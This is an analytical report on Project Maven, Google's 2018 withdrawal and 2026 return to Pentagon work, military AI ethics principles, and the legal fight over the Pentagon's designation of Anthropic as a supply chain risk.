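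The department's ethics principles have a much clearer connection to Google. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked Schmidt's panel, the Defense Innovation Board, for recommendations after the employees' revolt, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the review, said the Pentagon had to be "willing to impose some constraints" on itself and that the board was seeking out critics. He called their concerns valid because the department has legal authority to invade people's privacy and commit violence. But the board was hardly neutral, since its members included technology executives and it had, as The Intercept noted, compared the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

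The review took 15 months instead of the planned nine. On October 31, 2019, the board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, reliable, traceable and governable. These recommendations were non-binding, as Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* pointed out, but the Pentagon adopted principles based on them in February 2020.

All five words describe qualities that a system should have, whatever its job. Google's list, despite its loopholes, included things the company would not build. A targeting system could in principle meet all of the Pentagon's standards, so an engineer who objected to helping with targeting would have had little reason to reconsider. The standards might have done more to persuade an engineer who feared unreliable software that nobody could switch off.

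In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Suchman, who had helped write the academics' letter, said she worried that the Pentagon's principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She objected that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations, which was also the problem with the 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose. Broad wording makes some sense because the Pentagon uses AI for everything from repairs to intelligence and the technology changes quickly, but it also leaves most decisions to the officials the principles are supposed to restrain.

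While the Pentagon was courting engineers, it was withholding information about Maven. In December 2018 Lisa Hershman, its acting chief management officer, signed a memo exempting material about the project from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept (2019) published the memo the following March. The department said that some of the pages the outlet had requested contained trade secrets or private information, which the act already protects. But it claimed the right to withhold all of the pages under a law covering "critical infrastructure security information". According to The Intercept, Hershman argued that releasing essentially any facts about Maven could cause death and destruction.

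Some secrecy was reasonable, because an enemy who knew which objects the software missed could hide from it. That does not explain why every record of a contract or an ethics discussion would be dangerous, particularly when officers had publicly described the project's aims and methods a year earlier. The memo came after the Google controversy, but the timing alone does not show that officials wrote it to avoid another one. The memo did undercut Marcuse's offer to outside experts. He had said that the Pentagon owed them a "meaningful, verifiable commitment" if it wanted them to feel they were "the good guys", but they could verify little without records from Maven.

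## Lawfare looks back: Maven without Google, and Google's return

Lawfare examined Maven's history at length in July 2026, when the program was still exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Kraus was reviewing Manson's book, so he relied mostly on her interviews. He followed the program well past Google's withdrawal and doubted that the protest had made much difference.

### Maven after Google

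The Pentagon kept using Google's software after Google left. Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and Google's algorithms supported the work there until the contract ended in 2019. Another company, probably the one Kent Walker had declined to name in his email, then maintained the algorithms for the Maven team. Early in 2020 Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work, so the team, which had lost Google because of a protest, lost the software's maintainers for the second time in about a year.

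Cukor also needed someone to build the "Google Earth for war" he had hoped to get from Google. He called Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyze the data, not just build a fancy display for it. Palantir eventually agreed and spent six months building a pilot in competition with other firms. That pilot became the Maven Smart System, which shows Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. Some people accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. He denied it, and as far as Manson knows, no one upheld the accusation.

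With the new platform, Maven moved openly into targeting. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for that purpose in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a name meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia itself. These often included the elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location of something Ukraine might strike. The corps passed on 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Kraus doesn't report how many of the 267 were correct or how many Ukraine hit, so the figure shows the system's speed but not its accuracy.

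All the US military services now use Maven, and NATO acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* puts the size of the program at $13 billion.

The heaviest use so far has come in the 2026 war with Iran. Manson told Hendrix in April that US Central Command had reported hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 since. The command said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Manson's own reporting identified the software, which the command did not name, as the Maven Smart System, running both computer vision and Claude, Anthropic's large language model. She added that AI was not necessarily the reason for the high number of targets.

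People still review Maven's output, but their part in the process has shrunk. Manson, who studied the system in 2023 and 2024, found six points where a human took part in the cycle of decisions leading to a possible strike. Maven Smart System replaced the human at three and left them only a supervisory role at one. A commander still made the final decision. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

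### Whether the protest mattered

Kraus concludes that military AI, "viewed from afar", seems as inevitable as AI in other fields. Google's algorithms ended up in Afghanistan despite the outrage, he writes, and Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. He mentions a pointed skeptic of Maven who in 2022 took over the agency that had absorbed much of it and within a few years was fully convinced of the project's value. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

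He is right that the protest did not keep AI out of war, but it led Google to leave Maven, and the policy Google adopted in response stood for more than six years. Kraus calls the episode a "major setback" for the program, since Cukor lost the supplier he wanted most and had to start again on the display. The revolt was also part of the reason the Pentagon sought advice on AI ethics. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018.

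The protest's effect on the battlefield is harder to determine. That would require Google's delivery schedule for the display and a test of Google's algorithms against their replacements, and neither is public. If Google had stayed, it might have given Cukor a good map of the battlefield a year or two sooner. But Palantir might have displaced Google anyway, because it knew the customer and Cukor thought its software was the best. The evidence supports the conclusion that the protest changed who built Maven and probably slowed it somewhat, which is narrower than Kraus's conclusion.

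### Ten deaths in Kabul

Some of Maven's supporters think the delay led to deaths. In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in the strike. A member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on drone feeds had not been delayed.

Kraus would first have to show that Google caused the delay. The strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and the team had kept Google's algorithms running for part of that time. Manson describes many other obstacles, including reluctant military services, computer systems that predated the cloud, and software that stayed "extremely shonky" for years. Kraus would also have to show that a working version would have been running on that drone's video, that it would have marked something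 the crew had missed, and that the crew would then have held fire. Software that labels a figure as a person can help a crew that hasn't noticed anyone, but it is much less help to a crew that has seen the person and wrongly decided that he is an enemy. Kraus's only evidence is the LinkedIn post, which doesn't establish any of this.

The claim also conflicts with the idea that the protest changed little. If other companies quickly took over the work, Google's exit is very unlikely to have caused a fatal delay two years later.

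The Google engineer complained that nobody specifies how AI will save lives. This is harder to answer if the engineer meant how many lives Maven saves on balance. Researchers would need the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike in similar operations with and without the software. If the software halved the deaths per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians would die. Manson's figures for Iran count only targets, so researchers can't use them to work out how many lives Maven saves. She said the public would also need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

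Kraus finds the moral case for military AI less convincing given the motives of some people behind it. Executives can earn a lot of money from Pentagon work. The early Maven team reportedly "celebrated" a job applicant who said he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", and offered him the job. These motives are a good reason not to take insiders' assurances about civilian lives on trust. But they are weak evidence about whether the software protects civilians, which depends on how well it works and what commanders do with it.

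### Google goes back to the Pentagon

When Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles in February 2025, technology companies were already competing to supply the military with large language models. Manson told Hendrix that many of them had also learned to manage internal dissent by putting government work in one part of the company and letting employees who disliked it work elsewhere.

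On April 27, 2026, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". An "any lawful use" clause like this lets the government use a model in any way the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. According to Tom's Hardware, the contract includes language that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee some limits on surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published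 only a small portion of its contract.

Diane Greene admitted in 2018 that Google could not control every later use of its technology, and in 2026 the company agreed in writing that it would not try to do so. The old weapons pledge might not have prevented the agreement, since Gemini has many uses besides weapons, but removing the pledge let Google avoid an argument about its wording.

More than 600 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter on the day of the deal, urging him to reject it. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures. Alex Turner, another research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the terms "shameful". Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

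Google did pull out of one military project that year, a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop technology for directing swarms of drones by voice. When it notified the government on February 11, it officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an ethics review. (Manson told Hendrix that Anthropic had applied for the same challenge but was not selected.) This withdrawal is better evidence of a working ethics process than the JEDI withdrawal was, although the records as reported don't prove that the review caused it. The reviewers also knew what the product was for, which they wouldn't under the Gemini deal. Once Google has licensed a general-purpose model for any lawful use, the Pentagon can apply it to a new task without giving Google anything to review.

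### Why the staff had less leverage

The 2026 letter had about a quarter as many signatures as the 2018 letter, and current and former employees gave several reasons why organizing had become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that dispute. Word of Maven had first spread on one of these mailing lists. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one.

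Employees also had less leverage than in 2018, when a dozen resignations embarrassed Google, which feared losing talent. Layoffs have since made tech workers more cautious about their jobs, and some companies hope AI will replace some of their engineers.

The employees who spoke to Nolan were critics of the deal, and Google did not respond to her request for comment, but their account fits what is known about 2018. Greene reportedly dropped Maven because the backlash had been terrible for the company. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms, and according to Nolan so had Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, so Google was unlikely to stand out. Google could also argue that refusing was dangerous, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing.

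Public pressure could still change a contract in 2026. OpenAI amended its Pentagon deal within days, after customers boycotted ChatGPT and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Google's deal attracted much less attention.

### Governing military AI by contract

Kraus mentions the Anthropic dispute only briefly, but Lawfare had covered it closely since the winter. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defense contracts, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

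*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), published in Lawfare, argued that both sides were wrong to use private agreements to set rules on surveillance and lethal force. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, wrote that those rules ought to come from Congress and the courts. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can rewrite it without public debate. If the government breaks a term, the company can usually only seek a remedy afterward, often in money. Many of these deals also appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules, so a company has only the protections it negotiated.

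Tillipman was also skeptical of the limits OpenAI had negotiated. Its amended contract said that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The government would be the first to interpret those laws, and because of the word "intentionally", the prohibition might not cover information about Americans that turned up during another task. OpenAI placed more faith in technical safeguards that it would run itself. Tillipman thought these could be the most meaningful protection, because they can block a use before it happens, but she asked whether a safeguard would prevail if it blocked something lawful. Google's contract, signed seven weeks later, appears to favor the government on this point, since Google has to help adjust the filters.

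Her article mentions the Maven Smart System once, as the platform through which the military was using Claude, and never mentions the 2018 protest. But her argument applies well to Google's old position as a Maven subcontractor that could not supervise its customer. Anthropic's position was not much better, since its restrictions on military use were purely contractual. A federal court later found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

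Tillipman is persuasive about what contracts can't do, but Congress may not write the rules she wants any time soon. Until it does, a company that drops its contractual limits may be giving up the only specific limits that exist. Refusing to sell, as Google did in 2018, is cruder but easier to enforce, at least before the military comes to depend on the product.

### Lawfare's forecast and the courts

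Two other Lawfare articles, both published on March 2, predicted that the Pentagon would lose in court. Neither mentions Maven. Rozenshtein and Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, compared the treatment of Anthropic to the administration's attacks on Harvard and on law firms. They wrote that the statutes did not give the government such powers, and that when Anthropic sued, readers should "expect it to prevail". Rozenshtein, a law professor and Lawfare's research director, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 13, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

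In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) focused on Section 3252, a procurement law that defines supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. They argued that an American company that openly insisted on two contract terms was not an adversary in this sense, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. They also noted that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national defense, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

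On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with nearly all of this. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated Section 3252. She accepted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but found that the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

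The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, explains how both rulings can stand. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition in Section 3252.

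This was the weak point in the Lawfare forecast. Endrias and Rozenshtein had written that both laws were aimed at foreign threats and differed mainly in procedure. They published before the Pentagon's formal notices, when Hegseth's announcement looked like a Section 3252 action. But Rozenshtein and Wittes had referred to "the statutes" in the plural, so their prediction was right about one case and, so far, wrong about the other.

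The government's argument is stronger than the insults in its public statements suggest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying the designation, cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He said they raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and told the court it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behavior in training. Endrias and Rozenshtein had conceded that a vendor able to restrict uses during an operation could be a "single point of failure". Maven had already lost two suppliers, neither of which meant to harm the military.

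That is a good reason to avoid depending on Anthropic, but a weaker reason to call it a security risk. The Pentagon conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in Lawfare on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

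In her September dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Google had signed its deal in April, less than three weeks after the same court refused to suspend the designation. Google had its own commercial reasons to sign, and there is no direct evidence that fear of the label persuaded it. But it faced no such threat when it withdrew from Maven.
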